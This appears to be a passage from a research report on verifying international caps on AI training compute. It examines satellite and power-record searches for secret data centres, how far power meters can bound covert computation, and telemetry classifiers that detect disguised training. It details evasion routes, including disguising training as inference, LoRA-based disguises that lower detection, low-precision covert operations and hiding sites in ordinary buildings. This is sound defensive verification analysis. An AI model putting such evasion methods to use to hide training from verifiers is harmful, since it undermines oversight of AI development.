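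The classifier's four misses are only weak evidence that it can't recognise small sites, because a classifier that recognised half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so recognition could begin to fail anywhere in that range. All the sites were known data centres that nobody had disguised, so even a perfect score above 10 MW doesn't show how well the classifier would find disguised ones. A search of a whole country would also need a very low rate of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of a million ordinary buildings, it would produce 10,000 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

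Some large sites may also escape detection. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data-centre building has no obvious fans outside, yet can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. That probably puts it above 10 MW. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as more densely packed chips produce more heat in the same space.

The computing power that fits under a limit in megawatts also depends on the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for its computing equipment, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 10 MW would support fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, according to an estimate in Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, so 10 MW would support about 12,000. As chips become more efficient,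 a building missed in satellite images can therefore hold more computing power.

### What public searches have found

Epoch AI runs the largest public search for AI data centres. Its catalogue began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and now lists 99 sites with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the catalogue covered 46% of global AI computing power on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%.

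The other half is not necessarily hidden, and a determined search might find more of it. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and most of the sites it lists are in the United States. It acknowledges that many data centres below 100 MW are missing and could add up to a lot of computing power. A site just below 100 MW might contain nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents, so some of the missing sites could be large by the standards of a compute cap.

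The catalogue also depends heavily on tips. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers then searched images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They have sometimes found data centres without a tip. For example, they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for a Meta site in Ohio, but that was in a business park where they already had reason to look. A secret site would have no press release, and it might not resemble the owner's other buildings.

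Once Epoch AI has located a site, it can estimate the site's power capacity reasonably well by counting the cooling units, measuring the fans and calculating how much heat the equipment can remove. About 80% of these estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. At Horinger, the cooling equipment implied a capacity of 286 MW, which Xataka reports Epoch AI compared with the substation's 304 MW and the backup generators' 230 MW. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its model produced an implausible estimate of 1.5 GW for one building.

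The Horinger case shows that this kind of measurement works in China, but it is weak evidence that anyone could find a secret site there, because Huawei had announced the project.

The Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images with company announcements at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna is building a 100 MW data centre. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork seems to have neared completion only in August. Satellites can therefore catch false statements about a known site. But an image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows only storage units and two fenced construction yards, so nobody could have told from it that a data centre was planned.

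In the study's other case, an aircraft photographed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis in April 2025, where the study says 15 were permitted. Residents complained, xAI began removing turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The people who commissioned the flight knew where to look and that they should compare the number of turbines with the permit. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that images are better for following construction than for finding unknown data centres, and that even very large ones may look too generic to identify without knowing their location.

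### What electricity records can show

Utility records offer another way to search, because chips that run day and night draw steady power, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Meters inside a known site could reveal more about how it is used, but a search for unknown sites starts from each customer's total draw from the grid.

A steady 10 MW load is easy for a utility to notice, but many customers have a legitimate reason for one. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that this is probably an undercount. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. They average 75 MW each, and the largest use up to 500 MW. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants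 also run continuously.

Suppose a verifier lists every steady load above 10 MW in a country, removes the declared data centres, and is left with 1,500 sites, one of which is a secret data centre. A site picked at random has a less than 0.1% chance of being the secret one. The list would still be useful, since inspectors could visit every site within a year by covering about 30 a week, if the host state let them in. Images could shorten the list by ruling out sites that are obviously smelters or paper mills.

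The list of possible sites grows quickly as the power threshold falls. Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 1 MW, and large hospitals, cold stores and telephone exchanges can have similar loads. At 100 kW, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, a site would be one of millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers in the United States.

Utility records also miss a site that shares a connection with a much larger user. If a smelter normally draws 300 MW and its consumption varies by 5%, an extra 10 MW is within that variation. Utilities also have no record of power that a site generates itself. Large generators are often visible from above, as the turbines in Memphis were, so a site that avoids the grid may become easier to find in images. This is the best argument for using both records and images, but a data centre disguised as a factory could evade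 both, because people expect a factory to have cooling equipment and a large electricity bill.

### Permits, purchases and people

Public records can also reveal data centres. In the United States, data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often give the address, the owner, and the number and capacity of the generators. Many local governments publish these documents online. Epoch AI uses them to find exact locations and estimate future capacity, but notes that much less is available in some other countries.

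Chinese documents have revealed plans that US export controls were meant to prevent. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) summarises a Bloomberg investigation of investment approvals, tenders and company filings. Bloomberg found that Chinese companies hoped to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai, with about 70% of the planned computing power in a single compound. US officials doubted that the companies could obtain so many, because they believed only about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China. Epoch AI's later, much higher estimate of smuggling suggests that the officials' figure was far too low. That estimate doesn't show that the Xinjiang sites received their chips, and the plans and tenders are evidence only of what the companies intended.

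In a more recent case, the chips were already installed. A Vietnamese article in An ninh Thủ đô, summarising another Bloomberg report, describes filings to Chinese regulators from November 2026 that showed servers with restricted Nvidia Blackwell chips in a Chinese data centre. How the chips got there is unclear. In both cases, the companies had no reason to hide their plans from Chinese authorities. If China had joined a compute cap, a secret project would probably file no such papers or give a false description in them.

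Buying equipment for a data centre leaves records outside the site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' documents could reveal a hidden one. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which examines training runs spread over many small sites, favours financial and procurement intelligence for the same reason. It estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B under Scher and colleagues' proposed limits would cost about $441 million, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost several billion dollars. A company would struggle to hide such sums from auditors and banks. A state that controls its own banks could hide them much more easily, although purchases from abroad would still involve foreign sellers.

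People who work on a secret project know things that cameras can't show. If 200 people understand what a site is for, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of telling the verifier, the chance that nobody does so in a year is 0.99^200, or about 13%. With 20 people, it is about 82%. Small sites are therefore harder to find through human sources too, as Koopmanschap and Barten conclude.

The assumption of independence is optimistic, however, because in a country where informants go to prison, the same fear may keep all 200 people silent. Whistleblower protections help most when a company is hiding a site from its own government. If the government is the violator, a whistleblower needs a safe way to contact someone abroad, and the verifier has to judge whether the story is true.

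### Under water, under ground or in an ordinary building

A site can be much easier to notice during construction than afterwards. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) studies an extreme case, a hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Underwater data centres are sealed steel capsules cooled by seawater and connected to the shore by a cable that carries electricity and data. Existing ones are much smaller than the hypothetical cluster. Microsoft's largest experiment used 240 kilowatts, while the cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts and about 75 to 100 capsules.

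Satellites could hardly detect such a cluster in operation. Light and radar don't reach capsules 35 metres down, so the remaining possibility is warm water at the surface. The temperature rise depends on how much water carries the heat away:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

A cubic metre of seawater takes about 4 million joules to warm by 1°C. At that rate, 200 MW of heat would warm a current of 0.17 metres per second by about 0.3°C if the heat mixed across a width of 100 metres and to a depth of 10 metres. Coastal currents are usually faster, which would make the rise smaller, and sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5°C even in relatively stable regions. In a nearly still lake, a similar calculation gives a rise of 0.7°C, or as much as 2.4°C in summer, so a thermal satellite would have a better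 chance of detecting the heat there.

Underwater microphones might do better, because electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that a microphone could pick up the cluster from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A state's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometres from its coast, so the verifier would probably need consent or a covert operation. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the verifier would have to send an underwater vehicle with sonar to confirm what it had heard.

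Construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables that this cluster would need. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find ships that stop doing so. Satellites can also watch the few shipyards that can build the capsules.

The cluster would also need repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a 100,000-chip cluster would be interrupted every half hour. Not every interruption requires someone to touch the hardware, and a state could install enough spare equipment to leave many faults unrepaired. But some common repairs involve unplugging or cleaning optical connections by hand, and ships that kept returning to the same place would attract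 attention.

This evidence helps only if someone is watching at the right time. A state could have laid the cable before the agreement began, or pass it off as an ordinary commercial link. Teague and colleagues consider an underwater cluster technically possible but much less likely than the alternatives on land.

A data centre in a mine or an excavated cavern would be easier to repair, and digging it could look like mining or civil engineering. It would still have to release its heat. Seismic and acoustic sensors can detect compressors and fans underground, but only if the verifier places them close to the site. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search a whole country, and note that damping the vibrations could keep them from detecting the site.

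An ordinary industrial building is the easiest disguise of the three. Equipment can arrive in normal deliveries, staff can come and go without attracting notice, and construction requires no rare ships or unusual excavation. Teague and colleagues expect completed sites on land to be easier to find than underwater ones, but they think that being easier to hide during construction probably makes up for this. A data centre disguised as an ordinary industrial building is therefore the most important of these cases for a verifier, and the one where satellite searches work worst.

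### What intelligence agencies might add

All these estimates come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. They intercept communications, recruit informants and have better satellites than commercial companies. They can also combine clues that outside researchers never see together, such as a missing shipment of chips, an engineer who has changed jobs and a new power line. *Are you secretly training AI?* (Cankaya, 2024) argues that someone hiding a large training site might mask any single sign of it but would struggle to mask several at once. The argument is theoretical, but it describes how an agency would probably work.

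Some of the intelligence agencies' advantages may be smaller than they seem. For instance, intercepting a site's internet traffic would reveal little about training, because nearly all the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the building. A state running a secret project also has its own intelligence service to protect the project.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without the other side's cooperation, using intercepted signals, human sources, satellites, infrared sensors and chip supply records. It compares this to the agencies' tracking of nuclear material in support of international inspectors. The recommendation suggests that the agencies don't have a complete picture of foreign computing power, though outsiders can't know how much is missing.

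Even a good agency may have only a strong suspicion about a particular building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes combining satellite images and open sources with inspections of suspect sites. It also proposes that inspectors check the design of declared data centres for hidden rooms, a practice taken from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both kinds of inspection require the host state's consent, so an agreement would have to secure the right to inspect before any particular building came under suspicion.

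## Does a data centre's power draw reveal how much it computed?

A power meter can show that a data centre is busy, but its readings alone put only a loose limit on how much the chips computed. Once a prover has declared a site, a verifier can measure the electricity going in, which is evidence of computation because every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested how much this evidence reveals on Nvidia's older A100 chip. They found that even a verifier who also checks the declared number format may be unable to rule out covert compute equal to 116% of what the chip can do at full speed in that format. With much more information, the figure might fall to about 6%, but verifiers can't yet obtain all of it.

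### Metering a known site

AI chips contain power sensors, but a verifier can't rely on them because the operator controls the software that reads them. The operator could invent readings or replay old ones, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. The readings can also be inaccurate. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 Nvidia chips for *Part-time Power Measurements* and found errors of about 5%. On the A100 and H100, the sensor sampled power during only 25% of the running time, and the same program could produce readings from 80 to 200 watts.

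A verifier would therefore want its own meter. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and used fluctuations in the current to tell training from inference, not to estimate how much the chip computed. An ordinary electricity meter can measure total energy, but their probe could not have, because it doesn't register steady current.

Deciding where to put the meters is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a few standard meters could cover a whole data centre, whereas metering each chip precisely might require a new component between every chip and its power supply. But a meter for the whole site also records the electricity used by ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling, which the verifier has to subtract. At a 10 MW site with 10,000 H100s, the H100s draw up to 7 MW. If the verifier's estimate for everything else were 0.5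 MW too high, the error could hide the consumption of 500 H100s, enough to complete a 10^24 FLOP run in two months.

A meter also misses any electricity that doesn't pass through it. Inspectors would have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators, and could check whether the reading is plausible given the site's cooling equipment and heat output. Batteries could flatten the rises and falls in power that reveal training, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham acknowledge in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), but they can't hide a month's consumption because the operator has to recharge them through the meter.

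### Why one reading fits many workloads

Even a perfect meter would leave a large uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power draw as

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

Overhead is the power that the chip draws whether or not it is computing, for example because some current leaks through its transistors. If every operation used the same amount of energy, the verifier could subtract the overhead from the measured power and divide by the energy per operation to get the number of operations per second. But the energy an operation uses depends on how many bits switch between 0 and 1, how much circuitry they pass through, and the square of the supply voltage. The operator can influence all three, and the power meter doesn't measure any of them separately. A chip can therefore draw the same power whether it performs many low-energy operations or a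 few high-energy ones.

The number format has the largest effect on the energy used per operation. An operation on 32-bit numbers moves more bits through more circuitry than one on 8-bit numbers. When Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices (tables of numbers) on an A100 in five formats, the most energy-intensive format typically used 13.5 times as much energy per operation as the least. An operator may also be able to choose the format for a given calculation. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) found that Nvidia's newer GB200 was about 40% more energy-efficient at multiplying large 32-bit matrices when it computed the answer using 16-bit operations.

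Power draw also depends on the data being processed, because a circuit uses energy mainly when a bit changes. Multiplying zeros changes very few bits. In the A100 tests, changing only the data changed the energy used per operation by a factor of 1.88. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes earlier A100 measurements by Bhalachandra and colleagues, in which a calculation on random numbers drew 67% more power than one of the same size on fixed numbers. Another group found differences of nearly 40%. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that random inputs draw more power because they make more bits flip.

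Fetching a number from memory can use far more energy than calculating with it. For an H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes 0.52 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and 11.68 picojoules for each bit moved to or from the chip's main memory. At those rates, fetching one 16-bit number would use as much energy as about 360 operations. Memory use made only a 4% difference in the A100 tests, because every number in those matrices took part in 2,048 multiplications. Kimpson and colleagues would expect a much larger effect for work that reuses its data less.

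Finally, energy per operation depends on voltage. On the H100 and GB200, the operator can request a clock speed and the hardware then sets the voltage, according to *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026). By default, chips tend to run at the highest clock speed that power and temperature allow, and *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains that these speeds also draw the most power. Kimpson and colleagues could not control the clock on their machine, so they estimated its effect. If voltage varies by about 10% in either direction, energy per operation varies by a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)², or about 1.5. This seems a reasonable estimate. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, cites a study in which reducing an A100's power limit from 250 to 150 watts cut the energy needed for inference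 by about a third, although that saving applies to the whole chip and not just its arithmetic.

Leaving voltage aside, the most efficient combination in the A100 tests used 0.786 pJ per operation and the least efficient used 19.5 pJ, a factor of about 25. A reading of 100 joules could therefore mean anywhere from 5 trillion to 127 trillion operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposed estimating operations from power, but it anticipated this problem and warned that a verifier might only learn a "menu of options" for what a chip had done.

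### How much can hide behind declared work

The prover's declaration narrows the possibilities, because the verifier only has to work out what else the same energy reading could include. Suppose a driver declares a 500-kilometre journey, fuel receipts show 50 litres, and the car uses between 6 and 10 litres per 100 kilometres. The receipts are consistent with the declaration, but a driver who drove economically would have used only 30 litres and could have driven about another 333 kilometres on the remaining 20, given enough time. Covert computation is limited by energy and time in the same way.

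Kimpson and colleagues express the result as β (beta), the largest amount of covert compute that the meter readings cannot rule out, divided by the number of operations the machine could perform in the same period at its peak speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, covert compute equal to half of the machine's capacity could go undetected. The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and that the declared work took place, which the verifier would have to confirm separately, for instance by re-execution.

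The verifier has to accept any energy total that an honest operator could have produced, including one with expensive data and high overhead. A prover that ran the declared work as cheaply as possible could spend the difference on covert operations. If h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, then

energy limit = h × (highest declared cost − lowest declared cost) ÷ covert cost + overhead band ÷ (covert cost × peak speed)

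The costs are in energy per operation, and the overhead band is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead that the verifier must allow for. The energy limit rises with h because more declared work leaves more room for savings. Covert operations also need time on the machine, and there is less of that when the declared work takes up more of it:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × peak speed in the covert format ÷ peak speed in the declared format

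Both limits apply, so β is the smaller of the two.

In their main example, the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the covert work uses 8-bit integers. The A100's published peak speeds are 312 trillion operations per second for the first and 624 trillion for the second, so the covert format is twice as fast. The declared work costs between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, a covert operation costs at least 0.51 pJ, and the overhead band is 41.2 watts. This gives

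energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 41.2 W ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312 trillion per second) = 2.14h + 0.26

capacity limit = 2 × (1 − h)

| Declared use of the machine (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

The worst case for the verifier is a β of 1.16, when declared work takes up 42% of the machine's time. β can exceed 1 because the covert format is twice as fast as the declared one, so the remaining 58% of the time is enough for covert work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared format. The verifier has to plan for this case because the prover decides how much work to declare. If declared work fills all of the machine's time, there is no room for covert compute, however uncertain the machine's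 energy use is.

This calculation counts the operations that the chips execute, which can be more than a developer would normally report. Chips often repeat calculations during training instead of storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that reports a run of 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. An agreement would have to specify whether declarations include the repeated work. Otherwise an honest operator might appear to have hidden a third of its computation, or a dishonest one could claim repetitions that never happened.

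### How well the A100 figures hold up

Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used by declared work across combinations of five number formats, two patterns of memory use and six kinds of data. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ comes from the 16-bit tests alone, because they assume the verifier has checked the format. They measured the overhead by taking 25 readings while the chip was doing no declared work. These ranged from 62.9 watts before any program had started to 96.2 watts just after heavy computation. Allowing for a 5% meter error at each end widened the gap between the lowest and highest values to 41.2 watts.

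To measure how much energy covert computation uses, the researchers ran a fixed amount of declared work in each ten-second test and added different numbers of 8-bit multiplications. Total energy rose in an almost perfectly straight line, by 0.53 pJ for each added operation. They used 0.51 pJ, the lower end of the statistical uncertainty. Dividing the covert work's total energy by its number of operations would have given a figure about 0.26 pJ higher, because it would have included energy that the chip would have used anyway. This would have overstated the energy used by covert computation and made the meter look more reliable than it is.

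A β of 1.16 may not be attainable in practice. It combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive covert work, and a single run may not be able to achieve all three. It also uses published peak speeds. In the programs that Kimpson and colleagues ran, the 8-bit format was only 1.25 times as fast as the 16-bit format, which would reduce the worst case to 0.91.

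The researchers therefore tested how much covert compute a real run could hide. On another A100, they compared pairs of ten-second runs with the same number of declared operations. One run used data that takes more energy to process and did nothing else. The other used data that takes less energy and added covert 8-bit operations until the two runs' energy use roughly matched. The covert work counted as undetected if the run's total energy stayed below the average for honest runs plus three standard deviations. When declared work used 10% of the chip's capacity, the second run hid another 19%. When declared work used 21.6%, the second run hid another 41%, although the formula would have allowed 72%.

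The worst case for this kind of meter therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 under the conditions of these tests. Even 0.41 is a serious weakness, since the hidden work was almost twice the declared work. But the covert operations used only about 0.54 pJ each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which produces nothing useful. The test shows how many operations a meter can miss, but not that anyone could train a model with them.

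With these programs, a run that included covert operations could no longer finish within ten seconds once declared work exceeded about 24% of capacity. Applying the formula only up to that point gives a worst case of about 0.77. Kimpson and colleagues don't offer this as a safe limit, because a prover might write faster programs. But the result suggests that a verifier who knows how long the declared work should take can learn more than one who looks only at total energy.

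### What more information would achieve

The worst case falls if the verifier can narrow the range of energy each operation might have used. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far it would fall as they add pieces of information or assumptions one at a time. Each row of this table includes the information and assumptions from the rows above it.

| Added information or assumption | What changes in the calculation | Worst-case β |
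|---|---|---|
| The verifier has checked the declared number format | Declared cost is 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | 1.16 |
| The verifier can observe clock speed and memory use | Range of declared costs narrows | No figure |
| The verifier re-executes the declared work | Uncertainty in declared cost falls to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Covert work resembles the model layers they measured | Covert cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
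| The chip was active throughout | Overhead band falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |

Re-execution lets the verifier measure how much energy the declared work uses with its real data. Without it, the prover could use data that takes little energy to process while the verifier had to allow for data that takes more. The verifier's hardware will still differ slightly from the prover's. Three more A100s of the same model gave figures within 2 to 3% of one another, so Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ, which gives a worst case of 0.34. At 0.2 pJ, which they suggest for hardware from different makers, the worst case would be 0.54. With identical hardware it would still be 0.26, because re-execution doesn't reduce the uncertainty about overhead.

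The difference could be much larger if the verifier used the wrong model of chip. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compared Nvidia's B200 with the closely related B300. The B300 used 2.3 times as much energy per image on one image-recognition network and 3 times as much on another, but slightly less on a third. A verifier would therefore need the same chips as the prover, and probably the same software. If it underestimated the differences, honest operators would set off false alarms.

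The figure of 0.34 also depends on knowing the prover's clock speed, and this dependence is the most important weakness in the sequence. If the verifier re-executes the work at a different clock speed from the prover's, the voltages will differ too, and the energy per operation could differ by a factor of about 1.5. Kimpson and colleagues calculate that the worst case would then remain at about 1, so re-execution would add very little to the original check on the number format.

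They discuss three ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form the operator can't falsify, the site could lock the clock at an agreed speed, or the verifier could try to detect the speed with an antenna, since circuits give off radio waves at the frequency they switch at. They consider none of these ready for use. They give no figure for observing the clock alone, because they didn't measure how much the clock affects the cost.

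The reduction from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about the prover that can't be confirmed with a meter. Kimpson and colleagues replaced the multiplications by zero with a layer from Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, processing real text. They tested two versions and cautiously estimated that the one using less energy needed 2.53 pJ per operation. The same unexplained energy is therefore enough for only about a fifth as many operations. If the assumption is right, it helps even without re-execution, because putting 2.53 pJ into the original formula gives a worst case of about 0.40. But other useful computations might use less energy per operation than these two examples.

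The last step assumes that the chip had a program and its data loaded throughout, which rules out the low overhead of a chip that has just been switched on. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining 0.059. If the verifier could measure overhead directly, the worst case would fall to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider what happens if covert work must use 16-bit numbers, which they think serious training on an A100 would require. The worst case then falls from 1.16 to 0.66 before re-execution, and from 0.34 to 0.23 after it. This assumption is weaker for newer chips. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a model with 12 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, mostly with 4-bit numbers. The results closely matched those of 8-bit training. By the usual rule of thumb, the run took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the strictest proposed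 cap.

Covert work can also do more computation by using lower precision. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) found that 4-bit operations ran about four times as fast as 16-bit ones on the B200. If the A100's energy figures stayed the same, raising the speed ratio from two to four would increase the worst case from 1.16 to about 1.56. It would increase further if 4-bit operations used less energy.

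### From one chip to a data centre

These β figures all come from one chip model, the A100. Kimpson and colleagues measured energy with the chip's built-in counter, whose accuracy Nvidia doesn't publish. That was reasonable in a laboratory where nobody was trying to cheat, but an external meter would also record power-supply losses and electricity used for cooling. Uncertainty about these would widen the overhead band and raise β. The tests also covered only a narrow range of clock speeds. A prover using a wider range might exceed 1.16, so that figure isn't a guaranteed upper limit even for the A100.

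The calculation doesn't yet extend to a whole data centre, where the prover can choose which chips do which work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* illustrates the problem with two servers. The first can perform either 100 operations of task A or 200 of task B, while the second can perform either 200 of A or 100 of B. A prover could report 100 operations of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but give each server the task it does best. It would then complete 400 operations while reporting only 200. The verifier could require the prover to allocate the declared work efficiently, but it would need to understand the servers well enough to recognise an inefficient allocation.

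A rough calculation still shows what these fractions could mean for a cap. A site with 10,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in a month at peak speed. If the A100 fractions applied to the whole site, which nobody has shown, a β of 1.16 would leave room for about 3 × 10^25 covert operations a month, and a β of 0.41 for about 10^25. Even a β of 0.059 would leave room for 1.5 × 10^24 a month, more than the strictest cap allows for an entire training run. It would matter much less under the loosest cap, 10^27 FLOP, because a covert run would take more than 50 years to reach that cap at this site and more than five years at one with 100,000 H100s.

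## Can a verifier tell forbidden training from permitted computing?

A verifier with good access to a chip can usually tell whether it is training a model or running one (inference). But reinforcement learning could let most of a forbidden effort pass as permitted work, because this form of training consists largely of inference. This distinction matters because most proposed caps restrict training and leave inference legal. A data centre that answers customers' questions for a month may perform as many operations as a forbidden training run, so even if a power meter could give an exact count of operations, it wouldn't show whether the operator had broken the rule.

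### What training does that inference doesn't

To train a large model, an operator typically puts copies of it on many groups of chips and gives each group different text. Each group uses its text to calculate proposed changes to every parameter, called gradients. The groups average their gradients, update all the copies in the same way and begin the next step. In inference, one copy can answer a question without exchanging data with the others.

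Scher and Thiergart used Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta mostly trained in groups of 128 H100s, to estimate how traffic differs between training a model and serving customers. The gradients for 405 billion parameters fill about 810 GB at two bytes each, and a training step took 6.2 seconds, so each group would have to send and receive about 131 GB per second. If the same group were reading customers' text, it would receive only about 85 KB per second, 1.5 million times less.

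A verifier can use this difference either by looking for signs of training on each chip or by slowing the connections between groups of chips until large training runs become impractical.

### Recognising training from a chip's behaviour

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a chip's own sensor readings reveal training (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026). They took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speed and memory use, none of which exposes the model or its data. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. They had disguised 421 of the training runs.

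Their classifier is a random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote on whether a short stretch of readings, typically 30 seconds, comes from training. On runs it had not learned from, it was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. At a site where 100,000 chips were all doing inference, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 at any moment. Longer observation would clear most of them if the errors were random, but some legitimate programs may resemble training every time they run. The verifier could also demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more training.

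The tests on disguised training are more relevant to a treaty. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them, producing 20 families of disguise, such as imitating other programs or mixing training with inference. A classifier trained only on undisguised work missed some families completely. To test how well a verifier could detect a new disguise, they then left one family at a time out of the classifier's training data. The classifier detected 95.2% of the disguised runs on average, excluding two families for which the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. For those two, it detected between 43% and 87%.

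The disguise with the lowest detection rate used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. LoRA normally adapts an existing model, so this weakness matters most for rules on further training of existing models. But a single H100 would need about eight years to reach 10^23 FLOP, the threshold in the strictest proposed ban on such training, so a violator would need many chips. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips, because the traffic between chips made it detectable. However, those tests used at most eight chips in one server and did not let the evader study the classifier.

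All these results assume that the sensor readings have not been falsified. Because operators can forge them, Rahman and Tajdari would require hardware that protects the readings and signs them before they reach the verifier. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this problem by measuring timing and memory behaviour that reflects how heavily a chip is working. Their approach is meant for cases where the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it.

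The external probe that Gargiulo and Kulp used on an H200 also avoids forged readings. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work by 17 language models and 25 other programs, and their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in power draw when the chip updated the parameters, a step limited mainly by how fast memory can supply data.

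Every training recording in the study contained at least one complete update. Each step of Meta's run took 6.2 seconds, so a five-second recording could have missed the update entirely, and a verifier would need to record for longer.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises, each on a classifier that had not been trained on examples of it. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, which again used LoRA, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looks for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. But they added the rule to fix this weakness, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how the classifier would handle a disguise nobody anticipated.

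The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model. At the upper end, a run would take a little over three times as long. That delay might deter a company, but it might not deter a state. Scher and Thiergart expected that a state could disguise training as inference at an acceptable cost. To make this harder, they suggested giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. The inspectors would record how each approved workload behaves and later investigate anything that didn't match. An evader would then have to imitate a particular program closely, not just look roughly like inference. The inspectors would see very sensitive information, and they would have to return whenever the operator introduced a substantially different workload.

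### Slowing the connections between chips

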